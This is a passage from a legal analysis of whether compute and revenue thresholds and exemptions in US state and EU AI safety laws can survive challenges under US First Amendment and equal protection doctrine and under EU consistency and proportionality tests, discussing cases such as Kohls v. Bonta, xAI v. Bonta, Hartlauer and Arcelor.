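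The SB 976 lawsuits also affect how an AI developer should sue. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not challenge the feed rules on behalf of individual members, because each member's feed works differently. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then brought their own cases. In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bonta* (August 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the rules for the three companies. The judge concluded that a feed built by predicting what will interest each user does not express the company's own message, even though employees design the system and choose its goals.

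A developer that claims a state has singled it out should therefore sue in its own name and bring evidence about its own models. If it objects to a duty to test or secure a model, it must also show that the duty burdens its speech, because the newspaper cases protect speakers. The state could use the August 2026 ruling to argue that a model's statistical predictions are not its developer's message. That argument is much less useful for defending a duty to publish a safety framework, because the company has to write that document itself.

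### A law with a compute threshold and a revenue threshold

Suppose a state requires safety frameworks only from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Illinois uses this combination for its whole law, and SB 53 uses it for its heaviest duties. Perhaps a dozen companies meet both thresholds.

Whether a dozen companies looks like a suspiciously small group depends on which companies they are compared with. They are a tiny minority of all the companies that train AI models, like the 14 newspapers out of 388 in Minnesota. But they may be nearly all the companies able to build a frontier model, in which case the law would look more like the cable rules in *Turner*. The state would argue for the second comparison because other companies do not make the product that creates the risk.

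The compute threshold supports that argument. A model that takes more computing to train is generally more capable, so the state can present large training runs as the special characteristic that sets these developers apart. Market power, which the appeals courts mentioned in the social media cases, would not support the argument in the same way. It mattered in those cases because Florida and Texas were worried about a few companies controlling public debate, but it doesn't make a model more useful to someone building a weapon.

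The revenue threshold is a rough measure of ability to pay. Because SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, a small AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could exceed the $500 million threshold before selling anything. An independent laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would fall below it, although it could easily afford to write a safety framework.

A challenger's best comparison is a developer that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but has $400 million in revenue. The state cannot say that this developer's model is too small to worry about, because it exceeds the state's compute threshold, so only revenue explains the exemption. If no such developer exists, though, the revenue threshold makes little practical difference, and the state can say that it regulates everyone at the frontier.

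To show deliberate targeting, a challenger would look for evidence of how legislators chose the number. SB 53's proposed revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, so a challenger would want to know which developers earned between those figures and whether any of them had asked for the change. Lobbying disclosures and committee records are the obvious places to start, since legislators can often refuse to hand over internal documents.

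Public statements by the bill's supporters may also help, but a court following the Eleventh Circuit's approach would give them little weight. The law's text is more useful. An exemption that fits one company and has no connection with safety would be powerful evidence, as would an official finding that criticised a company's opinions. If the attorney general enforced the law only against the governor's critics, a company could bring a separate retaliation claim even if the thresholds were valid.

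California could answer that SB 53 has nothing like Long's circular or Florida's theme-park exemption. Its thresholds are round numbers that apply to any developer that grows past them, and New York and Illinois adopted the same ones. The regulated companies compete with each other and include some of the richest in the world. They can also defend themselves politically, since legislators dropped the planned audits after opposition to the bill. A challenger could reply that exempting smaller developers deprives the large companies of natural allies, which is the danger O'Connor described.

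California would also have a better defence than Minnesota if it could show that it often spares smaller businesses. For example, one trigger for its consumer privacy law is annual revenue of about $25 million. But this comparison also helps the challenger, because SB 53's threshold is roughly 20 times higher, and a company earning $400 million would fall below it without being a small business.

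The state might argue instead that revenue indicates risk, because companies that earn more usually have more users who could misuse their models. But a threshold based on the number of users would measure that directly, and SB 53's findings refer to sparing smaller companies a burden. Under strict scrutiny, judges expect the government's real reason, not one its lawyers devised for the lawsuit.

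A court probably would not apply strict scrutiny just because the law covers a dozen companies, since even the law that named TikTok received only intermediate scrutiny. The objection would be a greater threat to the law if the court had already chosen strict scrutiny because safety frameworks require developers to give opinions. California could then try to defend the threshold of 10^26 operations with evidence about what the largest models can do. It would have little to support the $500 million threshold except the cost of compliance, and a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably afford to comply.

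## What happened when AI laws were challenged over their exemptions

Companies and satirists have challenged the exemptions in three state AI laws. California's AB 2839 restricts election deepfakes, its AB 2013 requires developers to summarise their training data, and Colorado's SB 24-205 was aimed at discrimination by automated systems. None of these laws addresses catastrophic risk, and only the deepfake case appears to have produced a direct ruling on exemptions.

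### Election deepfakes: Kohls v. Bonta

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies as "Mr. Reagan", used generative AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody ad for the 2024 presidential campaign. AB 2839 applied to digitally created or altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for authentic, if it was likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in an election's outcome. Anyone who received such content could sue.

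Kohls challenged the law together with the satirical website the Babylon Bee and another content creator, Kelly Chang Rickert. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against them in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

AB 2839 left out, or treated more gently:

- deepfakes that made a candidate look good or increased confidence in an election;
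- candidates' deepfakes of themselves, if they added a disclaimer;
- broadcasters, which could also use a disclaimer and, like internet sites, did not have to pay damages;
- satire and parody, if the creator labelled it as manipulated.

Judge Mendez said the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not ones that helped. He also said its easier rules for candidates, broadcasters and websites discriminated between speakers. He applied strict scrutiny because of these distinctions and the law's focus on elections as a topic. California had already agreed that this was the right test.

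The challengers also argued that such a selective law could not really serve the state's interest in fair elections. Mendez rejected that argument and found the interest compelling, citing evidence that deepfakes had deceived voters, such as robocalls that imitated President Biden and told people in New Hampshire not to vote.

The California law challenged in *Kohls* failed mainly because it restricted too much speech. Defamation, privacy and copyright law already covered some of the harm, and California could have limited the ban to false statements about when and where to vote, or allowed only injured candidates to sue. A lawyer who cites *Kohls* on underinclusiveness should acknowledge that its central holding is about overinclusiveness.

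The law's gaps were decisive only on the last issue, whether any of the law could survive. California asked Mendez to remove the rule on how large a satire label had to be. The required text would have filled the screen in many videos, and the state argued that a smaller label would not be a serious burden. Mendez had also suggested earlier that he might be able to save a rule requiring candidates who portrayed themselves in audio-only content to include a disclaimer.

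Mendez refused to save either provision. With the general ban gone, creators of satire would have to label their work, while someone who made a non-satirical deepfake to fool voters would not. California had shown no special interest in labelling satire or candidates' own videos. Mendez concluded that both provisions would be underinclusive "for singling out certain speakers", and quoted *Williams-Yulee*, the judicial fundraising case, to support the point that such a law does not advance a compelling interest.

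California's law, as passed, banned deceptive deepfakes but let satirists avoid the ban by labeling their work. Once the ban was no longer in force, the labeling requirement burdened only satirists.

The same thing could happen to a safety law that bans the release of any model that fails a weapons test but lets open-weight developers release one with a public warning. If a court struck down only the ban, open-weight developers would still have to publish warnings about those models, while a company selling access to an equally dangerous closed model would have no duty. SB 53 is less exposed to this problem because its lighter duties apply to every frontier developer. If a court struck down its safety framework requirement, large and small frontier developers would still have to publish the same basic report.

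Mendez's reasoning about viewpoint does not apply well to compute thresholds, which do not depend on anyone's opinions. That reasoning also made the case easier for the challengers to win. California argued that AB 2839 had some lawful uses, since it covered some defamation and fraud, but Mendez replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it. A developer challenging an entire safety law could not use that argument, and would normally have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh the lawful ones.

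The ruling's discussion of speakers is more relevant to the frontier laws, some of which exempt particular institutions, such as universities in New York. But Mendez relied on distinctions of speaker, topic and viewpoint together, and the Supreme Court has accepted distinctions between speakers when a real difference justifies them. *Kohls* better supports the narrower argument that a state must explain why it burdens some speakers but not others who may do more harm.

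*Kohls* also shows how an exemption can make a law vague, a problem that a numerical compute threshold avoids. Whether AB 2839 covered a video could depend on whether the video hurt or helped a candidate. Mendez pointed out that a fake clip of a politician calling for open borders might do either, depending on who watched it. At oral argument, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody.

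California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where Liberty Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in March supporting the challengers. Mendez's decision does not bind other courts, and a Ninth Circuit ruling would matter much more to SB 53.

### Training data: xAI v. Bonta

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. The law has three exemptions, which LawAI describes as covering systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security and defence systems available only to federal entities.

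xAI objected to these exemptions in a single paragraph of xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on January 16. The company argued that sorting models by purpose is a proxy for sorting them by viewpoint. In its account, California had decided that some ideas, such as the training data of military models, are "important enough to be kept secret", while less-favoured ideas, such as the data behind a creative-writing model, are not. xAI said that the law's asserted purpose of identifying bias confirmed the discrimination, and that the court should therefore apply strict scrutiny.

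xAI cited *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) for the idea of a proxy. The Supreme Court warned in that case that a government cannot disguise a rule about subject matter as a rule about a sign's function or purpose. But it sided with the city, which had treated signs differently depending on whether they advertised something at the same location.

xAI's argument has a weakness that the *Austin* warning does not fix. AB 2013's exemptions depend on what a product does, and a product's function is not an opinion. Two companies with opposite politics would both have to publish summaries for their chatbots, and neither would have to for a system that only helps to fly aircraft. The exemptions do favour some subjects over others, in the sense that developers must describe certain kinds of data and not others. That would support a claim of content discrimination, which can also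 lead to strict scrutiny, but it is a less serious charge than favouring one side of a debate.

In a footnote to the motion, xAI also used the exemptions to support its claim that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation. It cited them as proof that the state "clearly recognizes this information as valuable". If the state lets defence contractors keep their training data confidential, it presumably accepts that publishing such data can do damage. California could answer that military and commercial secrets deserve protection for different reasons.

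xAI did not make the standard underinclusiveness argument in its motion. When it reached the question of tailoring, it said that the summaries were useless to consumers, that test results would serve them better, and that the law reached back to models released in 2022, including ones few people still use. It did not say that the exempt systems left consumers uninformed.

It would have been hard to argue that the exempt systems are comparable to Grok, xAI's chatbot, given the law's aim of informing consumers. California says the law helps people choose between AI products, and people don't choose a chatbot by comparing it with a system sold only to the federal government.

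Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give customers information relevant to choosing a model, and applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces long passages of the order.

Bernal rejected the claim that California wanted to change the output of xAI's models. xAI had quoted language about biased data, but that language came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Bernal saw nothing in the law that let the state censor a model because of its data.

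The exemptions do not appear in the published passages or in Sokhansanj and Arnold's analysis of the order. Bernal chose *Central Hudson* over the strict scrutiny that xAI said the exemptions required. But that choice gives a state weaker support than a reasoned ruling that purpose-based exemptions are neutral, and a government lawyer should not cite the order as authority that they are.

Bernal left open whether the law was valid. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win under *Central Hudson* once the parties had gathered evidence, for instance by showing that summaries do little to help consumers decide. A developer challenging a safety law at this early stage should expect similar treatment. If it claims that exempt models are as dangerous as its own, it will need test results when it asks for the injunction.

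On appeal, xAI again argued that California was discriminating by viewpoint, Transformer reported. In a March brief in another case, xAI (2026) had told the Supreme Court that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny. If the Ninth Circuit accepts that broader position, xAI will not need to rely on the exemptions to obtain strict scrutiny.

California answered in July that the summaries give consumers facts about a product, which it called "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

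The outside groups supporting California also focused on the level of review. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summaries to an ingredient label and asked for the lenient *Zauderer* test. No heading in the group's brief concerns the exemptions. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a separate brief arguing for relaxed review of laws that increase the flow of accurate information about commercial products.

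At the November 18 hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. Her question about how much a state can require did not address whom it can exempt. Developers still have to post their summaries during the appeal, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

The Ninth Circuit's treatment of California's climate disclosure laws gives some idea of how it might approach SB 53. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). SB 53's safety frameworks and risk assessments resemble the blocked financial risk report more than a measurement of a company's own emissions.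 Both climate laws apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, but the court still let part of the reporting go ahead.

AB 2013's exemptions would be harder to defend in a safety law. A system built solely for network security is irrelevant to someone choosing a chatbot, so exempting it does little to weaken a law meant to inform consumers. In a law meant to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, the same exemption would leave out models that might give attackers the information they need about software vulnerabilities. Drafters who copy exemptions from one AI law into another should check each one against the new law's purpose.

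SB 53 has no general exemption for security or aviation models. Its exclusion for lawful federal activity is the nearest equivalent to AB 2013's defence exemption. xAI's argument that an exemption is an admission would also be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

### Discrimination by AI: xAI v. Weiser

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024 to regulate AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required companies that develop or use such systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The definition covered deliberate unequal treatment and unlawful differences in outcome between groups. But it excluded the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

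xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the law. The US Justice Department intervened on the company's side. Both claimed that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause.

An equal protection claim about diversity is much stronger than those most AI companies could bring, because courts apply strict scrutiny when a government classifies people by race, whether or not the law affects speech. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected diversity as a justification for considering race in university admissions. A challenger could argue that Colorado had done something similar by prohibiting discrimination in general but permitting it when it served diversity.

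Colorado could have argued that an employer that advertises a job more widely has not yet chosen anyone by race, and may reject nobody as a result. It could also have argued that the exclusion merely left certain private conduct unregulated and did not order any company to favour a group. A challenger would have replied that a state cannot make the legality of discrimination depend on whom the discrimination helps.

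Winning on this point alone might not have helped xAI, because a court could have removed the exclusion and left the duty of care in place, making the law broader. To escape the duty, xAI would have needed to show that the exclusion could not be separated from the rest of the law, or that the duty itself was unlawful, for example because it pushed developers to adjust their systems by race.

SB 24-205 had other exemptions that more closely resemble those in frontier laws. It relieved some AI users with fewer than 50 employees of several duties, and it made allowances for banks, insurers and others that already followed comparable rules. None of these exemptions depends on race or sex, so a court would normally apply only rational-basis review to an equal protection claim against them.

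The allowance for companies under comparable rules is a useful model for drafters. It rests on the claim that other rules already control the exempt risk, which answers a charge of underinclusiveness better than the cost of compliance does. It works only if those rules address the same harm. For example, a bank's duty to monitor its lending software for bias would be a poor reason to exempt the bank from a rule about biological weapons.

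No court appears to have decided the equal protection claims. The court stayed the case, and Colorado then replaced SB 24-205 with a new law. The same claims would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those laws do not classify anyone by race or sex. Courts also often apply strict scrutiny when states discriminate against resident noncitizens, so a state that imposed safety duties only on developers owned by noncitizens would invite a similar lawsuit.

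When a legislature replaces a law, a claim for an injunction against the old version usually ends, unless the new version repeats the defect. A developer that sues over an exemption therefore risks having the legislature rewrite it before a judge rules. The developer may then have to start again against a statute with different gaps, and it will have no precedent to use against other states.

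## Apply the EU tests of consistency, proportionality and equal treatment

EU judges generally examine gaps in a member state's rules more closely than gaps in EU legislation. A member state that restricts business between member states must justify the restriction, and a single exemption that it cannot explain may be enough to defeat it. When the European Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) adopt EU legislation, judges intervene only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. A company would therefore find it harder to challenge the thresholds in the AI Act, which is EU legislation, than to challenge a national AI law, where the Act leaves room for one.

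The EU's Court of Justice developed both standards. Its main cases on gaps in a law's coverage concern dentists, betting, steel and guns, so lawyers must apply them to AI rules by analogy.

### Dental clinics in Austria

Hartlauer, a German company, wanted to open private dental clinics in Vienna and in Wels, in Upper Austria. Austrian law required authorisation, which the authorities could grant only if another clinic was needed. Vienna refused after an official expert counted 2,207 inhabitants per dental practitioner and concluded that they already had enough care. Upper Austria refused after looking at waiting times. But a group practice, which dentists run together as partners, could open without any test of need, however large it was.

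In *Hartlauer Handelsgesellschaft mbH v Wiener Landesregierung* (2009), the European Court of Justice found that Austria had restricted the freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in another member state. Companies can usually prove a restriction easily, because any national measure that makes setting up less attractive counts as one, even if it treats local and foreign companies alike. Austria then had to show that its rule served an important public interest, was suitable for that purpose and went no further than necessary.

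Austria argued that new clinics would take patients away from dentists who had contracts with the public insurers, and would increase the amount of treatment the insurers had to pay for. The European Court of Justice accepted that a state may plan medical care for such reasons, but found the rule unsuitable because it failed the consistency requirement. Under that requirement, a national law must show a real concern to achieve its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner".

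To reach that conclusion, the judges compared clinics with group practices. The two could have similar premises, equipment and numbers of dentists, and they generally offered the same treatments, so many patients wouldn't notice a difference. Dentists were partners in a group practice and employees in a clinic, but the judges found no evidence in the file that this affected the kind or amount of care they provided. Group practices could therefore draw patients away from the contracted dentists just as clinics could. Austria didn't explain why only clinics would strain public finances.

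The authorisation system also gave officials too much discretion. Vienna had not fixed or published the ratio of patients to dentists that would count as a need. Upper Austria estimated waiting times by asking local dentists, who were Hartlauer's potential competitors. In its formal ruling, the Court mentions both the inconsistency and the excessive discretion, so a challenger who can point only to a gap should rely on the Court's reasoning, which treats the inconsistency as a problem in its own right.

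Suppose a member state required developers to get approval before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted non-profit laboratories. A company from another member state could argue that the models should be compared as the judges compared the clinics, by what they can do and who can use them. A developer's legal form would matter only if the government could show that it changes the risk, for example because non-profits let fewer people use their models.

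### An age limit with four exceptions

At 68, German dentists had to stop treating patients under the public health insurance scheme, which covered about 90 percent of the population. Domnica Petersen reached that age in 2007 and challenged the limit as age discrimination. In *Domnica Petersen v Berufungsausschuss für Zahnärzte für den Bezirk Westfalen-Lippe* (2010), the European Court of Justice used the consistency requirement from *Hartlauer* to examine the limit's exceptions, even though her case did not involve free movement.

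Older dentists could keep working in areas that were short of dentists and fill in for colleagues who were ill, on leave or in training. The judges accepted both exceptions because they ensured that patients could get treatment. Some dentists who had joined the scheme before 1993 could also continue until they had practised in it for 20 years, which helped them qualify for a pension. The judges accepted this exception too, because it covered a precisely defined group and would eventually end.

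The remaining exception was that the limit did not apply to private practice outside the public scheme. Whether this invalidated the age limit depended on why Germany had it. If the aim was to protect patients from dentists whose skills had declined, the limit could not stand, because the exception left private patients unprotected, had no end date, could apply to any dentist and probably affected a considerable number of patients. But the exception was irrelevant if Germany wanted to control public spending on health or make room for younger dentists in the public scheme.

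The Court left the German judge to determine the limit's real aim. The parliament's explanation for the original 1992 law had mentioned rising costs and the younger generation of doctors. Germany's constitutional court had nevertheless upheld the limit as a protection for patients, and thought it did not matter that the official reasons did not mention patients' health. A government that changes its explanation during a lawsuit can therefore end up with an aim that its own exemptions contradict.

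The exception for private practice followed from the German law's scope rather than its text, but the judges examined it in the same way as the written exceptions. A member state therefore couldn't protect a compute threshold from this kind of review by arguing that the threshold sets the law's scope and exempts nobody.

The aim would matter just as much for an AI law. If a state required safety tests only for models that public bodies buy, it could defend the rule as control over what the government itself uses. It would have trouble defending the same rule as protection against biological weapons, because anyone could use an untested model from the private market. But the judges read the health exception strictly because it allowed age discrimination, so the state might get a little more leeway than Germany did.

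### Betting and slot machines

Carmen Media, a bookmaker in Gibraltar, wanted to offer sports bets online in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The state had given a publicly owned company a monopoly on sports betting and most lotteries, mainly to prevent gambling addiction. Private companies could still run slot machines and take bets on horse races.

The German court hearing the case noted that slot machines carried the highest risk of addiction, yet the federal government had recently relaxed the rules for them. Cafes could install three machines instead of two, and the minimum game length had fallen from 12 seconds to 5. Licensed casinos had also increased from 66 in 2000 to 81 in 2006, although casino games were more addictive than sports betting.

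In *Carmen Media Group Ltd v Land Schleswig-Holstein* (2010), the European Court of Justice accepted that a government may keep a monopoly on some gambling games and license private operators for others, because games differ in their stakes, speed and number of players. But if the authorities were encouraging people to play riskier games outside the monopoly, especially to raise revenue, a national court could conclude that the monopoly was no longer a suitable way to fight addiction. Germany could not excuse the inconsistency by saying that its states regulated betting while the federal government regulated slot machines.

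The European Court of Justice's press release, *The public monopoly of the organisation of sporting bets and lotteries* (2010), stated that the German monopoly did not pursue its aim consistently. But the release covered several parallel cases as well as *Carmen Media*, and the *Carmen Media* judgment itself left that conclusion to the German court.

Schleswig-Holstein had also banned online gambling but exempted online lotteries for up to a year. The exemption was meant to help two companies that worked almost entirely online, with 140 and 151 employees, change their business. The judges accepted it because it was short, applied only to lotteries, was open to every affected operator and came with safeguards such as a monthly limit on stakes. They also accepted that a state could ban games online and permit them elsewhere, since constant access, isolation and anonymity made online gambling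 more dangerous.

A member state could use the point about online gambling to justify different rules for two ways of releasing the same AI model, if it had evidence that one of them makes misuse easier. It could also give existing developers a year to comply without weakening its case. Its case would be much weaker if it restricted one kind of model because of the risk of cyberattacks while subsidising an exempt kind that was more useful to attackers.

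### A more lenient test for EU legislation

Judges give the EU's own lawmakers more freedom. *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019) concerned a 2017 directive that tightened the rules on civilian guns after terrorist attacks. The Czech government argued that the directive was disproportionate. The European Court of Justice replied that lawmakers have broad discretion when they must make political, economic and social choices and assess complex evidence. A court asks only whether the measure they chose was manifestly inappropriate, not whether it was the best one. Lawmakers also have some discretion in how they establish the basic facts.

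Even with this discretion, lawmakers must base their choices on objective criteria and consider whether the aim justifies the burden on businesses. If someone challenges a measure, the lawmakers must be able to set out "clearly and unequivocally" the basic facts they relied on. Judges assess the measure using the information available when the lawmakers adopted it.

The Czech government complained that the Commission had proposed the directive without a formal impact assessment. The judges said important legislation should normally have one, but lawmakers may do without it in particular circumstances if they have enough other information. Here the lawmakers had two evaluations of the earlier gun rules, nine other studies and the results of several consultations.

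The Czech government also pointed out that the country had recorded only one offence with a newly prohibited type of weapon in ten years, and that it was unintentional. The judges relied instead on studies covering more of Europe, which found that attackers had lawfully held virtually all of the guns used in mass shootings. Judges could similarly reject an AI company's argument that its type of model has never caused a catastrophe, but only if the lawmakers had comparable studies. Mass shootings had already happened, unlike the disasters that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

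### Steel, chemicals and aluminium

The leading case on gaps in EU legislation is about the market in greenhouse gas emission allowances that the EU created in 2003. From 2005, each plant in the scheme needed a permit and had to surrender enough allowances to cover its emissions. At first the scheme covered only carbon dioxide from a limited range of activities, including energy, steel, minerals and paper.

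Arcelor and other steel companies asked France to stop applying the EU emissions trading scheme to them. They complained that plastics and aluminium makers competed with them and also emitted carbon dioxide, but were outside the scheme. France's highest administrative court thought the complaint raised a real problem and referred it to the European Court of Justice. In *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), the European court treated plastics as part of the chemical sector and aluminium as part of the non-ferrous metal sector.

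The judges first considered whether the steel, chemical and non-ferrous metal sectors were comparable, given the directive's purpose and the principles of environmental policy. The directive aimed to reduce emissions at the lowest cost. All greenhouse gases contribute to climate change wherever they come from, and any sector that emits them could trade allowances, so the judges found the three sectors comparable. The EU institutions had argued that chemicals and non-ferrous metals emitted far less than steel, but the judges did not consider the amounts essential at this stage. They did not consider competition between the sectors decisive either.

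Next, the difference in treatment had to disadvantage the steel companies. The institutions argued that it did not, because the other sectors would have to cut emissions by more expensive means. The judges held that the steel companies were disadvantaged because they had legal duties under the scheme that the other sectors lacked, even if trading turned out to be profitable. National measures against the other sectors could not offset this disadvantage.

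The institutions then had to justify the difference in treatment with objective criteria and give the Court the information to check those criteria. They cited a 2001 report with emission figures for 1990, and the steel companies found a figure in the same report that supported their own case.

| Sector | Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | In the scheme at first? | Role in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
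| Steel | 174.8 | Yes | The Court's point of comparison for non-ferrous metals |
| Chemicals | 26.2 | No | Disputed; the Court relied on the number of plants instead |
| Non-ferrous metals | 16.2 | No | Low enough, next to steel, to justify leaving the sector out |
| Pulp and paper | 10.6 | Yes | The steel companies' counterexample |

The judges accepted the exclusion of non-ferrous metals because steel emitted nearly 11 times as much. For chemicals, they relied on administrative burden. The chemical sector had about 34,000 installations, while the whole scheme covered only about 10,000. Including them could have disrupted a new and complicated system, so lawmakers could leave the sector out at first.

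The steel companies had a good reply: lawmakers could have included only the largest chemical installations, since just 96 produced nearly 59 percent of the sector's emissions. But their figures came from a register that counted "facilities", and one facility could contain several installations. The judges therefore couldn't tell how many installations were responsible, and rejected the argument. A company challenging an AI threshold could make the same mistake by presenting figures about developers when the law applies to individual models.

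The judges never directly answered the point that pulp and paper was in the scheme although it emitted less than non-ferrous metals. They said only that lawmakers did not have to set an emissions threshold for each sector and could choose whole sectors instead. The same court's decision in *Hartlauer* three months later suggests that a national government would have had to explain such an anomaly.

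The EU's lawmakers could cover only some sectors at first because the scheme was new and complex, and because too many participants might have disrupted it. But they had to choose those sectors by objective criteria, using the technical and scientific information then available, and review the scheme's coverage at reasonable intervals. The directive required a review, and in January 2008, before the judgment, the Commission proposed adding chemicals, aluminium and other non-ferrous metals. If the EU had kept the same gaps for decades without reviewing them, *Arcelor* would offer much less support.

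If the EU had written the rule in the earlier example, Company A could probably show easily that Company B's equally dangerous model was comparable. The EU institutions would find it harder to justify treating the two companies differently. A modest difference in computing could not justify the threshold as an elevenfold difference in emissions did, so the institutions would need evidence about the wider group of models on each side of it, or about how many developers the regulator could supervise.

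### An exemption that fits one country

The Czech government also attacked an exemption in the 2017 firearms directive. The directive prohibits automatic guns converted to semi-automatic, among other weapons. But a country may let former conscripts keep one such gun from their service for target shooting if the country has general conscription and has transferred guns to departing soldiers for the last 50 years. Only Switzerland, which follows the directive as part of the border-free Schengen area, met these conditions.

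The Czech government argued that the exemption was tailor-made for Switzerland and that nothing in the directive's aims justified a 50-year requirement. The judges agreed that only Switzerland qualified, but held that other countries were not in a comparable situation. Switzerland had long experience of tracing the guns and monitoring their owners, so there was reason to believe the exemption would not endanger the public. The Czech government had not identified any other country with such a system, even one that had run it for less than 50 years. Because it failed to show that any other country was comparable, the judges did not need to consider whether the difference in treatment was justified.

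The judges defined comparability much more narrowly here than in *Arcelor*, where every source of greenhouse gas was comparable in principle. The rulings can be reconciled because the emissions directive concerned a gas that does the same harm whoever emits it, while the Swiss exemption concerned whether a government could keep track of dangerous weapons. Comparability can therefore depend heavily on how a court describes the risk. An exemption for AI developers with a proven record of preventing the theft of their models would resemble the Swiss one, and a challenger would need to find an excluded developer with an equally good record.

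The directive let governments exempt museums, collectors, target shooters and others under strict conditions, and the judges relied on these exemptions in finding the ban proportionate. A drafter of an AI law could likewise use a narrow exemption with safeguards to show that the law burdens people no more than necessary.

### When a rule limits expression or business

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 11 and the freedom to run a business in Article 16. Article 52 allows limits on either right if they are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact and are proportionate. They must also be necessary and "genuinely meet" a public interest or protect other people's rights. Gaps in a rule's coverage are relevant to these last conditions, because a limit that leaves most of the danger unaddressed may not serve its purpose.

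The Court applies these conditions more strictly in some cases than in others. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), it said that public authorities may limit the freedom to run a business in many ways, and upheld a rule that made broadcasters with exclusive rights to major events share short news extracts. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it said that judges should review EU legislation more strictly when it seriously interferes with fundamental rights, and struck down a law requiring telecoms companies to store data about their customers' communications. A developer seeking stricter review would have to persuade the judges that a duty to publish a safety document, or a ban on releasing a model, interferes with expression as seriously as that law interfered with privacy. The argument would be stronger against a ban, since a duty to describe a product looks more like ordinary business regulation.

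### Compared with the United States

The EU and the United States allocate the burden of proof differently. Under American rational-basis review, the challenger must disprove every conceivable reason for a line, while under strict scrutiny the government must justify it. In the EU, a company that challenges a national rule must show that the rule restricts free movement and point to a comparable activity that the rule leaves out. The government must then explain the difference in treatment. A challenger to EU legislation must also show that the situations are comparable, which the Czech government failed to do. If the challenger succeeds, the EU institutions must produce objective criteria and the facts behind them. Lawmakers who defend a rule as a first step must meet a higher standard in the EU than under American rational-basis review. Oklahoma needed no evidence to exempt sellers of ready-made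 glasses and had no duty to reconsider the exemption, whereas the EU's lawmakers had to base their first step on the data they had and review it at reasonable intervals.

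## How a challenge to the EU AI Act's thresholds would reach court and fare

A company can no longer sue to annul the AI Act itself. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 12, 2024, and the deadline for a direct action passed in early October of that year. Few companies could have brought one anyway, because a private party challenging EU legislation must show that it is individually affected, and the EU courts interpret that requirement very narrowly. A developer can still challenge a European Commission decision about its model and argue in that case that the Act is illegal. It can also ask a national court to refer the question of the Act's validity to the Court of Justice.

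### Contesting a Commission decision

Article 277 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets anyone who challenges a decision also attack the legislation behind it, even after the deadline for a direct action has passed. Amazon used this route in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) before the General Court, the lower EU court, which hears companies' cases against the Commission first. The Commission had designated Amazon's store as a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon argued that the 45 million threshold was unlawful. The Commission replied that Amazon was really attacking the duties, which the designation decision had not applied. The judges let Amazon proceed because the decision depended on the threshold.

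If such a plea succeeds, the judges annul the decision and set the provision aside for that case only. They don't extend the duty to anyone else.

An AI developer first needs a decision to contest. Amazon had one because the Commission must designate each very large platform, but the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk applies automatically above 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that its model will reach it, and can submit arguments with the notification for treating the model as an exception. If the Commission rejects those arguments, the rejection is a decision addressed to the developer, which then has standing to sue and about two months to do so.

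A developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs can sue if the Commission designates that model individually. But it would probably have to challenge the Commission's power to designate models, since the Commission would not have relied on the presumption.

Enforcement decisions can also be challenged in court. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

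A company that wants the Commission to designate a rival's model has a much weaker position, because the Act allows the Commission to designate such models but doesn't require it to. Trade associations can support a member's case, as a German e-commerce association did for Amazon. But the Parliament, the Council and a consumer group intervened on the Commission's side in that case, so a developer can expect to argue against the lawmakers as well as the regulator.

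### Going through a national court

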